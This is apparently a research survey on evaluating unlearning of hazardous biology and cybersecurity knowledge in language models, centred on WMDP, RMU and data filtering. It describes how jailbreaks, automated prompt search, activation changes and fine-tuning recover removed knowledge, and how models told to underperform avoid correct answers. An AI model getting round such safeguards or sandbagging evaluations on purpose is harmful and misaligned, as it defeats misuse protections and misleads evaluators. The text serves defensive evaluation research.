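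Further training reversed that order. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, over ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Unrelated text can't teach a model biology, so the models with circuit breaking must still have had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a lot, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder for an adversary to obtain than computing power.

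These models also provide direct evidence that a model that never learned a hazardous subject can still be unsafe, because it could help someone who supplies the right document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defenses withstood further training and supplied text together.

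Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether imitating a reference model is enough, using models with 100 million weights trained on harmless subjects. In one experiment, the original model learned English and Korean, while the reference model learned only English. They trained the original model to copy the reference model's outputs in both languages until the outputs were almost identical. When they then trained both models on Korean, the original model learned it much faster. A new model that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same reference model learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did. An experiment with arithmetic had the same result.

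This is a serious problem for any metric that compares only behavior. The imitator would presumably have scored very well on FADE, even though its weights still held enough Korean for quick recovery. Matching behavior may be enough for a privacy evaluator whose adversary can only send queries, but it should not be enough for a safety evaluator whose adversary has the weights.

The finding led Lee, Foote and colleagues to a method called UNDO. It unlearns a subject, damages the model's weights with random noise, and then repairs the model by training it to copy the outputs of the undamaged version. They use the filtered model to measure the method's robustness:

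*robustness = (score with UNDO − score with unlearning alone) ÷ (score with filtering − score with unlearning alone)*

All three scores measure the unwanted ability after further training. If accuracy then reaches 80% with unlearning alone, 35% with UNDO and 20% with filtering, robustness is (35 − 80) ÷ (20 − 80), or 0.75, meaning that UNDO has closed three-quarters of the gap between unlearning alone and filtering. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model using 60% to 80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

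For WMDP, however, Lee, Foote and colleagues started from a released model, Gemma-2-2B, and had no filtered version to compare it with. UNDO slowed the return of both biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers had a reference model for Korean and multiplication but not for the hazardous subjects, as in the papers that test one method on both TOFU and WMDP.

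### The filtered model is not a ceiling

Rathi and Radford later refined the filters by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, since unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful texts. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins. The paper notes that nobody had tested how well filtering resists tampering in such models.

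In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a developer could do better than filtering. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a hazardous subject. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens. In the main experiments, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

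| Training | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent throughout | 390,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, gradient ascent during training made medicine about 20 times harder to learn than filtering alone did, with almost no loss of general ability. The same technique does great damage when developers apply it to a finished model. The added difficulty of learning medicine is over-unlearning by the privacy standard, but for a safety evaluator it is an improvement on the reference model. A metric that penalized it would discourage a better safeguard.

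The advantage is smaller on other measures. When Glarou and Jaggi tested the models on medical questions instead of on predicting medical text, the suppressed models stayed behind the document-filtered ones throughout the attack, but by the end were about level with the token-filtered ones. The figure of 2 million tokens isn't comparable with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted, because a model can get better at predicting medical abstracts partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning the facts that WMDP's questions test.

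## Why does accuracy near chance count as success?

Accuracy near 25% counts as success on WMDP because random guessing would produce about that score, and a model that can only guess gives an adversary no help with the questions. Evaluators can also use this figure to estimate how a model without the knowledge would score, so they don't need to retrain a reference model for comparison. The estimate is rough, however, because a model that knows no hazardous biology can beat 25% by spotting patterns in the answer options. A model too damaged to answer anything will also score about 25%.

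### How WMDP scores an answer

Li and colleagues show the model a question and four options labeled A to D, with no worked examples. They count whichever of the four letters has the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model's most likely reply is a refusal.

That rule may matter less than it seems. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B without any unlearning. The researchers removed the options from WMDP's questions, asked each question eight or ten times and counted the refusals. Then they asked the multiple-choice versions and let the models reply with any word, not just a letter. The models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended attempts, and they answered those questions about as accurately as the rest.

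Epifantsev and colleagues also measured the probability of a refusal at each layer of the network. On open-ended questions, it rose gradually from one layer to the next. On multiple-choice questions, it stayed near zero, and the models settled on a letter partway through the layers. The instruction to reply with a letter was the decisive part of the prompt. When the researchers disabled the ten components of Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of a refusal rose only from under 1% to about 5%.

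WMDP accuracy measures what a model knows, not whether it would refuse, so it suits a test of unlearning but is much less useful for predicting how a chatbot will respond to a dangerous request. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score is not necessarily unsafe. A high-scoring model may be unable to combine the facts into the steps needed to make a weapon.

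### Proxy questions and generalization

WMDP's public questions cover knowledge related to the most dangerous facts but not the facts themselves, so Li and colleagues had to assume that a model that loses the related knowledge will lose those facts too.

The WMDP Benchmark assumes that a model's accuracy on its public questions indicates its accuracy on more sensitive ones. It tested this with 122 biology questions that had been withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The result supports the assumption, but the test was small and covered only one model and one unlearning method. A model guessing on 122 four-choice questions would score between about 17% and 33% about 95% of the time. The withheld questions were also written through the same process as the public ones, so they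 probably resemble them more closely than an adversary's questions would.

Li and colleagues also wanted unlearning to remove a whole subject using a limited sample of texts. The biology sample made this easier, because it includes papers that the experts used to write the questions. A low biology score is therefore partly evidence that unlearning a paper carries over to questions about that paper. Cybersecurity was a harder test, because the researchers built its forget set by searching GitHub by keyword and keeping the passages that a language model rated most relevant.

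### RMU and the results of 2024

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), with the benchmark. When a model processes hazardous text, RMU pushes the activations at one layer toward a large vector in a fixed random direction, which makes them hard for later layers to use. On ordinary Wikipedia text, it keeps the activations close to the original model's. It changes the weights of only three layers. An earlier version, CUT, steered the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge, but they found that it worked because it made the activations larger, not because of the direction.

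The table shows their results. GPT-4 assigns the MT-Bench ratings, and higher is better.

| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B | SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
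| Yi-34B | None | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | None | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

RMU lowered both hazardous-knowledge scores much further than the three older methods did, while Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell by only one point. The comparison was a little unfair, because SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers, and SCRUB is known to work poorly without most of the relevant training data. Zephyr-7B's score on chemistry, which Li and colleagues did not try to remove, stayed at 45.8%. This is good evidence that RMU had not destroyed the model's ability to answer technical multiple-choice questions.

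### How near is 31.2% to chance?

When Li and colleagues announced the benchmark, they wrote that CUT had reduced accuracy to "random chance". Their paper describes RMU's results as near random, which is more accurate. The standard error shows how much a guesser's score would typically vary through luck:

*standard error at chance = √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ number of questions)*

On 1,273 biology questions, the standard error for guessing is 1.2 percentage points, so a guesser would score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. RMU's 31.2% is about five standard errors above chance, too far to be luck. That score means 397 correct answers, 79 more than expected from guessing.

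Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B was 38.7 points above chance on biology. RMU left it 6.2 points above, which is 16% of the original margin. Another way to see the change is to suppose that a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random:

*share of answers known = (accuracy − 25%) ÷ 75%*

On this assumption, Zephyr-7B had the knowledge to answer 52% of the biology questions before unlearning and 8% afterwards. In cybersecurity, the figures were 25% and 4%. Its final score is closer to chance in cybersecurity than in biology mainly because it started with less knowledge of cybersecurity.

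Some results from 2026 do reach chance. Turani and colleagues provide the closest comparison because they also used Zephyr-7B. The next table compares their cybersecurity result with RMU's results and the biology result from *Distinguishable Deletion*.

| Result | Before | After | Standard errors above chance | Share of above-chance score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B, biology (2024) | 63.7% | 31.2% | 5.1 | 16% |
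| RMU, Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity (2024) | 44.0% | 28.2% | 3.3 | 17% |
| RMU, Mixtral-8x7B, biology (2024) | 74.8% | 34.0% | 7.4 | 18% |
| Turani and colleagues, cybersecurity (2026) | 43.1% | 26.5% | 1.5 | 8% |
| *Distinguishable Deletion*, biology (2026) | 64.6% | 25.7% | 0.6 | 2% |

Neither 2026 score is distinguishable from guessing. But Turani and colleagues' method is meant only for services that keep the weights private. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, RMU itself scored 25.6% on biology, so the improvement since 2024 may come as much from different settings as from new methods.

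A score at chance doesn't prove that no knowledge is left. With an accuracy of 25.7%, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 28.1%, which is what a model would score if it knew 4% of the answers (about 50 questions) and guessed the rest. Newer models also start with far more knowledge. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78.1% to 86.4% for four models. If unlearning left the highest scorer, Llama 4 Maverick, with the same 16% of its above-chance score, it would still get 35%.

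### A free substitute for retraining

On a four-option test, random guessing scores 25% on average, so an evaluator can use that as the target without training anything. Privacy evaluators can't calculate their target in advance because it is the score of a retrained model. Avoiding the retraining saves a lot of money. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000.

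However, the 25% substitute represents a different kind of model from one retrained without WMDP's forget set. The retrained model would score 25% only if the questions depended on those documents, and *SHRED* offers evidence that most of the cybersecurity questions don't. Its word search found matches in the forget set for fewer than half of these questions. The researchers then read five of the matches closely, and only one document taught anything relevant to its question. One of the other four questions asks for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out rather than remember.

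*SHRED* estimates that the model learned the answers to roughly 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions from the forget set. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five examples, but it helps explain why the paper's method, which targets the forget set closely, lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only 3 to 5 points. A model retrained without those documents would probably score well above chance.

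A model that knows nothing about the subject should score at chance, and such a model is closer to what a safety evaluator wants. But a low score can't show whether a method removed the forget set's influence or disrupted the model's knowledge of the whole field. *SHRED* suggests that RMU's larger reductions come from disrupting knowledge of the field, including knowledge the model didn't learn from the forget set.

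### Ignorant models can beat 25%

Exam tricks that require no knowledge of biology work well on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42% for the same trick and adds that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. Some questions also give away the answer in their wording. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites a cybersecurity question about the purpose of a setting called "max_len", which sets the maximum length of a test input.

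O'Brien and colleagues also gave three language models the biology options without the questions. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three chose the right answer on 405 questions, while three people guessing at random would all be right on about 20. These models probably know a good deal of biology, and that may have helped them recognize a true statement among false ones, so their scores don't show how a model ignorant of biology would do. But choosing the longest option takes no knowledge, and the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored about 40%.

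If a model without the hazardous knowledge would score 40%, then RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score too far. It would have removed both the hazardous knowledge and the model's ability to use patterns in the answer options on biology questions. The estimate that 16% of the above-chance score remains would then overstate how much knowledge is left, and competing to lower the score from 31% to 25% could reward methods for disrupting the model. The 40% figure may be too high, since the filtered models could still have learned some relevant biology. No single baseline suits every model, because models differ in how much they rely on patterns in the options.

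Shuffling the options reduces luck but doesn't solve this problem. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports that the small model gemma-2b-it answered 172 biology questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options, which is practically impossible by guessing. It still answered 39 of them correctly in every order when the prompt left out the question.

O'Brien and colleagues instead dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. Their figures imply that the models would score 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining 868 questions, again from the options alone. That makes 25% a much better baseline, though still slightly low.

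Evaluators can also measure the baseline. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a test meant to detect whether a model recognizes a correct answer even when it hides this. On items the models did not know, recognition was between 0.30 and 0.42. After RMU, Gemma-2-9B's recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to its measured baseline of 0.35. The same result would have looked like leftover knowledge against an assumed baseline of 0.25.

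### Scores below chance

*Unlearners Can Lie* treats lower WMDP accuracy as a sign of stronger unlearning, but this holds only down to chance. A model that scored 5% would have to be using information about the right answers to avoid them. Clinical psychologists use the same reasoning to detect patients who fake memory loss, because someone who can't remember should score about as well as someone who is guessing.

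Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether this works on language models. He told three small models to underperform in four subjects, on questions with ten options, where chance is 10%. None of the 12 scores was significantly below chance. Llama-3-8B followed the instruction mainly by favoring two letters, E and F, which it chose 58% of the time regardless of where the right answer was. When Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely answer instead, the other two models fell well below chance in most subjects, to as low as 2.4%.

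A score far below chance is strong evidence that a model has the knowledge being tested, but a score at chance is only weak evidence that it isn't hiding any. Some low scores are innocent, because a model that always prefers one letter will do badly if that letter is seldom correct. An evaluator can rule out this explanation by shuffling the options. Chance on WMDP's biology questions is 25%, so a score of 20% should prompt as much suspicion as 30%. An average can also hide avoidance of correct answers, because a model that scored 50% on half of the questions and zero on the other half would get 25% overall.

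### Why a broken model passes

A model that answered "A" to every question would score about 25% on WMDP if the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. It would also score about 25% on MMLU, which is why evaluators report the two together. *ICCU* (2026), for example, pools about 14,000 MMLU questions to detect collateral damage. *SHRED* found that more aggressive training lowered cybersecurity accuracy further, but MMLU accuracy collapsed. Without the MMLU score, the more damaged model would have looked better.

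MMLU can miss serious damage because it is also multiple-choice. In the 2024 results, SCRUB left Zephyr-7B with 51.2% on MMLU but cut its MT-Bench rating from 7.33 to 1.43, so the model could barely hold a conversation even though it still answered many multiple-choice questions correctly. After LLMU, its MT-Bench rating was 1.00, yet it still scored 59.5% on hazardous biology. Written answers also matter when testing hazardous knowledge, and Fan and colleagues found that results from open-ended questions can differ from multiple-choice results.

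An average over MMLU's 57 subjects also hides damage to a few of them. RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's virology score from 52.4% to 25.9% and its computer security score from 65% to 45%, but the model's overall score fell by only one point. If all subjects were weighted equally, the loss in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

Li and colleagues consider these losses a fault, because MMLU tests introductory knowledge that a model should keep. O'Brien and colleagues leave virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlaps too much with WMDP. The fall to 25.9% in virology is therefore unintended damage by Li and colleagues' standard, but it could be part of the intended effect by O'Brien and colleagues' standard. Before running the test, evaluators need to decide which neighboring subjects a model should keep.

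## Why do safety evaluators try to recover the knowledge?

Safety evaluators try to recover removed knowledge because an adversary needs only one method that works. If someone can easily restore a model's original WMDP score, a score of 25% on ordinary questions does not protect against that person. Most unlearning methods tested this way had hidden much of the knowledge without removing it. The main difficulty with such a test is showing that it recovered old knowledge rather than teaching it to the model again.

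Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if even one method recovers significant accuracy, as long as the method either leaves the weights unchanged or trains the model on data that reveals little or nothing about the removed knowledge. Under this strict standard, the highest score from any test determines the result. If nine tests leave a model at 25% and a tenth raises it to 60%, the average is 28.5%, but an adversary would use the tenth. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) applies this idea in a metric called Max-JB, the highest WMDP accuracy that any of several jailbreak methods achieves. Chance raises the highest of many scores, but only slightly on a long test. If ten jailbreaks all left a model guessing on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the best of the ten scores would average about 27%.

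Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain why some privacy metrics don't meet this need. They reject membership inference for preventing misuse because it estimates whether a text was in the training data, not whether the model knows a particular fact. They also object to checking whether a model's outputs resemble those of a model that never saw the data, because this measures how readily the model uses its knowledge and misses hidden knowledge. None of the nine evaluations compared earlier gives reasons this direct. The second objection applies equally to WMDP accuracy. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, similarly points out that methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that the model's answers to held-out questions are enough to reveal leftover knowledge.

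Deeb and Roger also define complete removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. After complete removal, the weights would carry no trace of which year was right, so nobody could work it out from them by any method. In the language of information theory, the weights and the answer would share no information:

*I(weights after unlearning; correct answer) = 0*

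The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. Accuracy after a recovery test is a rough check on whether the weights still hold the information. High accuracy shows that they do, while accuracy near chance suggests that they probably don't.

### What different kinds of access allow

The tests differ in what they let the tester do, which also affects how easily they could teach the model something new.

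| What the tester does | Access needed | Could the test teach the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts | Queries only | Only if the prompts contain it |
| Reads internal activations | The model's weights | Slightly, if the tester trains a classifier on similar questions |
| Changes activations or deletes some weights | The model's weights | Very unlikely |
| Trains the model further | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | Yes |

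Some prompts fall between the first two rows. A tester may need the weights to run an automated search for an effective prompt, but anyone can type the prompt in once it is found.

### The first tests

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, February 2024) presented one of the first broad sets of recovery tests, a month before WMDP. None of the 17 earlier unlearning papers it lists had used jailbreaks or other languages, and only one had trained the unlearned model further.

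They tested Who's Harry Potter, a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The developers' metric, Familiarity, uses GPT-4 to rate how much the model's continuations draw on the world of the books. By that metric, unlearning had reduced the model's knowledge by 77%.

The unlearned model's Familiarity score stayed below the original model's when Lynch and colleagues asked in Spanish or Russian, and jailbreaks raised it only modestly. Further training on excerpts from the Harry Potter books brought it close to the original's. The largest discrepancy came from ordinary trivia questions, which involved no attack. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions, and on easy questions the right answer could be read from its activations just as often. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity favored the unlearning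 method, because it gives higher scores to text full of Harry Potter terms, which the method had trained the model to avoid.

These results concern a harmless children's novel, so they don't directly measure a safety risk. But Lynch and colleagues concluded that adversarial tests will be important wherever developers rely on unlearning to remove harmful capabilities.

In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues cite this work and say that a primary motivation for unlearning is to make knowledge irrecoverable. They ran two main tests on models treated with RMU. First, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations, using half of the WMDP questions for training and half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance. Then they ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cybersecurity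 question. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and over seven hours.

Two prompts are very little evidence, and Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative. They took the probe results as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially. But RMU changes only three layers, and they later concede that "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In an appendix, they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. The paper that introduced the benchmark therefore included a successful recovery test, though its main text emphasizes the recovery tests that failed.

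### How RMU's score came back

Łucki and colleagues ran a much wider set of tests on Zephyr-7B, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of leading unlearning methods. They compared RMU and NPO with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. To make the comparison fair, they trained the refusing model specifically on WMDP's subjects. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

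| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Prompts found by automated search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting some weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Changing activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Light further training | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

The share of the lost accuracy that a test recovers makes the methods easier to compare:

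*recovered share = (accuracy after the test − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)*

Light further training recovered 94% of the lost performance for RMU ((62.4 − 29.9) ÷ (64.4 − 29.9)), 81% for refusal training, and 51% for NPO. By this measure, RMU was weaker than refusal training, although Li and colleagues had proposed unlearning as the stronger protection because a jailbroken model can't reveal what it doesn't know.

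RMU did best when Łucki and colleagues only read the activations, a test much like Li and colleagues' probes, so an evaluator who ran only that test would have ranked it first. In all the other recovery tests, RMU regained the most accuracy and NPO the least. But NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score more, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%.

Changing the activations brought RMU fully back to its original score without any training. This is the strongest evidence in the table that the knowledge was still there, since the weights RMU produced were unchanged. Consistent with this, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes how unlearning can teach a model to treat words from the forget set as triggers, so that it answers even harmless questions badly when they contain those words.

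Some of these tests use the original model for comparison, but an adversary who had the original would have no reason to attack the unlearned one. Łucki and colleagues reply that an adversary can produce an equivalent model through further training, and they developed a version of the activation test that doesn't need the original. Even so, their results are better evidence about what the weights contain than about how a real attack would go.

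A model can also recover its multiple-choice score without becoming useful again. With the prompts from the automated search, the RMU model could hold a conversation about WMDP's questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prompts that best restored its accuracy did not always restore its ability to converse. When Hu and colleagues trained an RMU model further, it regained its multiple-choice accuracy, but they could not get it to complete sentences about the removed material. Recovery tests that report only WMDP accuracy may therefore exaggerate how much help an adversary would get.

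Adversaries who can only send queries have had less success. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 1,750% on models treated with RMU or an older method, LLMU. A rise that large multiplies a score by 18.5, so the score must have started below 5.5%. On a four-option test this would be far below chance, which usually means the model is avoiding the right letter or failing to give a valid answer. Łucki and colleagues describe the amount of knowledge recovered as moderate.

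### Old knowledge or new learning?

Further training is the most effective recovery test in many of these experiments, but also the hardest to interpret. If the training text contains the answers, even a model that never knew them will improve. A rise from 30% to 60% could then mean that the knowledge was hidden, that the model learned it from scratch, or some of both.

Hu and colleagues found this problem in the Harry Potter experiment. Lynch and colleagues had trained the model on parts of the first three books, which directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. The 94% figure for RMU has the same weakness, because the training used a few examples from WMDP's forget set. But Łucki and colleagues also trained the models on a few texts from WMDP's biology retain set, which excludes the papers in the forget set. RMU's score rose to 61.6%, a recovered share of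 92%, so the choice of text explains very little of the result.

To test whether unlearned knowledge could be recovered, Hu and colleagues trained unlearned models on public text loosely related to WMDP's questions but containing no direct answers to them. An LLM judge rated the models' written answers from 1 to 10. Answers from a model unlearned with gradient ascent averaged 1.27 before this training and 6.2 afterwards, close to the original model's rating. The judge rated relevance and quality, so the scores don't establish that every answer was correct.

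An experiment with first names suggests why training on related text can be enough to recover unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists of male names. They trained it again on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model then produced the pair in every trial if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% of trials if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them, so restoring one also restored the other.

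Deeb and Roger distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning more cleanly. They make a model unlearn a set of almost unrelated facts, such as the years of different historical events. They then train it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the date of one event doesn't help in guessing the date of another, so any improvement on the held-out facts must come from information already in the weights.

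They checked this assumption with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never seen any of the birth years was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest. Guessing would give about 25%, but 31.2% was the best result from several runs on a few hundred questions, so some of the excess is probably luck. They also checked that the recovery test could find knowledge known to be hidden, using a model built so that the birth years remained in its early layers while only its later layers learned to suppress them. Its accuracy on the suppressed birth years rose from 35% after unlearning to 83% after the test.

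WMDP's questions needed editing before Deeb and Roger could use them this way, because some rely on the same piece of information and others test a skill. They removed the overlapping questions and ran the test on Llama-3-8B with RMU and two other methods. They report a recovery rate:

*recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining*

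The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on facts that the model had learned in its initial training, including those in WMDP. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's, so it counts correct guesses as recovery. If the original model scored 70% after retraining, a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 61.6%. It would have regained 36.6 of the 45 points between chance (25%) and 70%, or 81%. A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 36%. The result is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but it doesn't mean that the test recovered 88% of what unlearning had removed.

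Methods other than RMU resisted recovery much better on the invented birth years, which the model had learned through fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. Recovery rates for these methods were below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. They tested only one such set of facts, but the difference matters for papers that run recovery tests on TOFU but not on WMDP, because TOFU also teaches its invented facts by fine-tuning. A method that resists recovery on TOFU may not resist it on hazardous knowledge from a model's initial training.

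### Tampering tests in 2025

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 11 attacks. Five attacks used only prompts, and the other six were model tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy and MT-Bench conversation ratings for five of the methods.

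| Model | Ordinary questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The other three methods reached 64% or 65% under tampering. Tampering recovered 91% of the accuracy lost through representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking. This method had the best balance between low WMDP accuracy and general ability and held up well against prompts, so an evaluator without access to the weights would have had good reason to approve it.

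TAR, designed to resist further training, was the only method that kept accuracy below 40%. But its MT-Bench rating shows that the model could barely write, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled with basic fluency. Its low score after tampering may therefore reflect damage as much as missing knowledge. Recovery tests, like ordinary WMDP accuracy, need a separate measure of general ability to help distinguish the two.

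The best prompt attack raised even the original model's score from 70% to 75%, so some of the unlearned models' gain may also come from better performance on multiple-choice questions in general. Such an improvement can't explain the tampering results, where the original model gained only one point and most unlearned models gained more than 30.

The choice of tampering test can also change how unlearning methods rank. Fan and colleagues found that methods like NPO generally resist training on the removed subject better, while methods like RMU better resist training on unrelated text. A developer could make either kind of method look better by choosing which test to report.

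Developers have not always run such tests before releasing a model's weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta didn't mention any tampering attacks in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Anyone could download those models and train them, so testing with prompts alone missed one of the most obvious risks.

### The relearning results of 2026

Rosati and colleagues counted the steps of further training it took for protected models to exceed 60% on WMDP's biology questions. They tested ten existing defenses with a range of training settings and ran each combination three times. Every defense failed at some setting. The table gives the average number of steps at whichever setting was fastest.

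| Model | Starting accuracy | Steps to exceed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprotected | 48.2% | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |
| Trained on filtered data | 40.8% | 126 |

The unprotected model also had to improve from 48.2% to over 60%. All the protected models therefore had to regain the accuracy they lost to unlearning and then gain about 12 points more. Those extra points could come from learning new biology or from practice with the test, so a target of 48.2% would have measured recovery more directly.

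Testing a range of settings was essential. At the gentlest setting, TAR was still at 30.7% after 510 steps, and RMU was at 55.8%. Someone who tried only that setting might have concluded that TAR was nearly immune to further training, but at other settings it passed 60% within about 70 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model resisted longest, at 126 steps, though in their own tests such models resisted up to 10,000. Steps differ between experiments in how much text is used, what the text contains and how strongly each step changes the weights. Step counts can therefore rank models within one experiment, but comparing them across papers means little.

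### Objections to recovery tests

One objection is that most of the results above concern an attack that RMU was never supposed to stop, because Li and colleagues left later fine-tuning out of their threat model. This is fair to RMU as they presented it, and an adversary limited to queries can't change a model's activations.

Che and colleagues reply that tampering tests are informative about closed models too. Evaluators can never try every prompt, so the worst result from prompt testing is only a lower bound on the harm users could cause. Across their 65 unlearned models, those more vulnerable to further training also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts, and further training usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompt did. They therefore suggest using the results of further training as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve, much as engineers test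 a building under heavier loads than they expect it to bear.

The tampering estimate may be too cautious to serve as a requirement. Representation rerouting reached 66% under tampering but only 28% under the best prompt attack. If the weights stay private, rejecting the model because of the 66% figure could mean giving up a useful protection. But the five prompt attacks were all known methods, and a model that resists those may still fail against an adapted one, as RMU did. The automated search that failed in Li and colleagues' test raised RMU to 53.9% after Łucki and colleagues adapted it. This shows that prompts which unlock the knowledge exist, though not that an ordinary user could find them, because the search needed the weights. Weights can also leak, which would expose a closed model to the same tampering as an open one.

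Another objection is that anyone can teach a model anything, so a successful relearning test proves nothing about unlearning. Łucki and colleagues accept that relearning is unavoidable but argue that it happens disproportionately fast. A capable model might also learn new biology quickly, so experiments that rule out teaching answer the objection better. Deeb and Roger tested facts that could not be inferred from the text used for retraining, and Łucki and colleagues restored the RMU model's score without training it. The objection is still a good reason to distrust any result from training on the forget set without a control.

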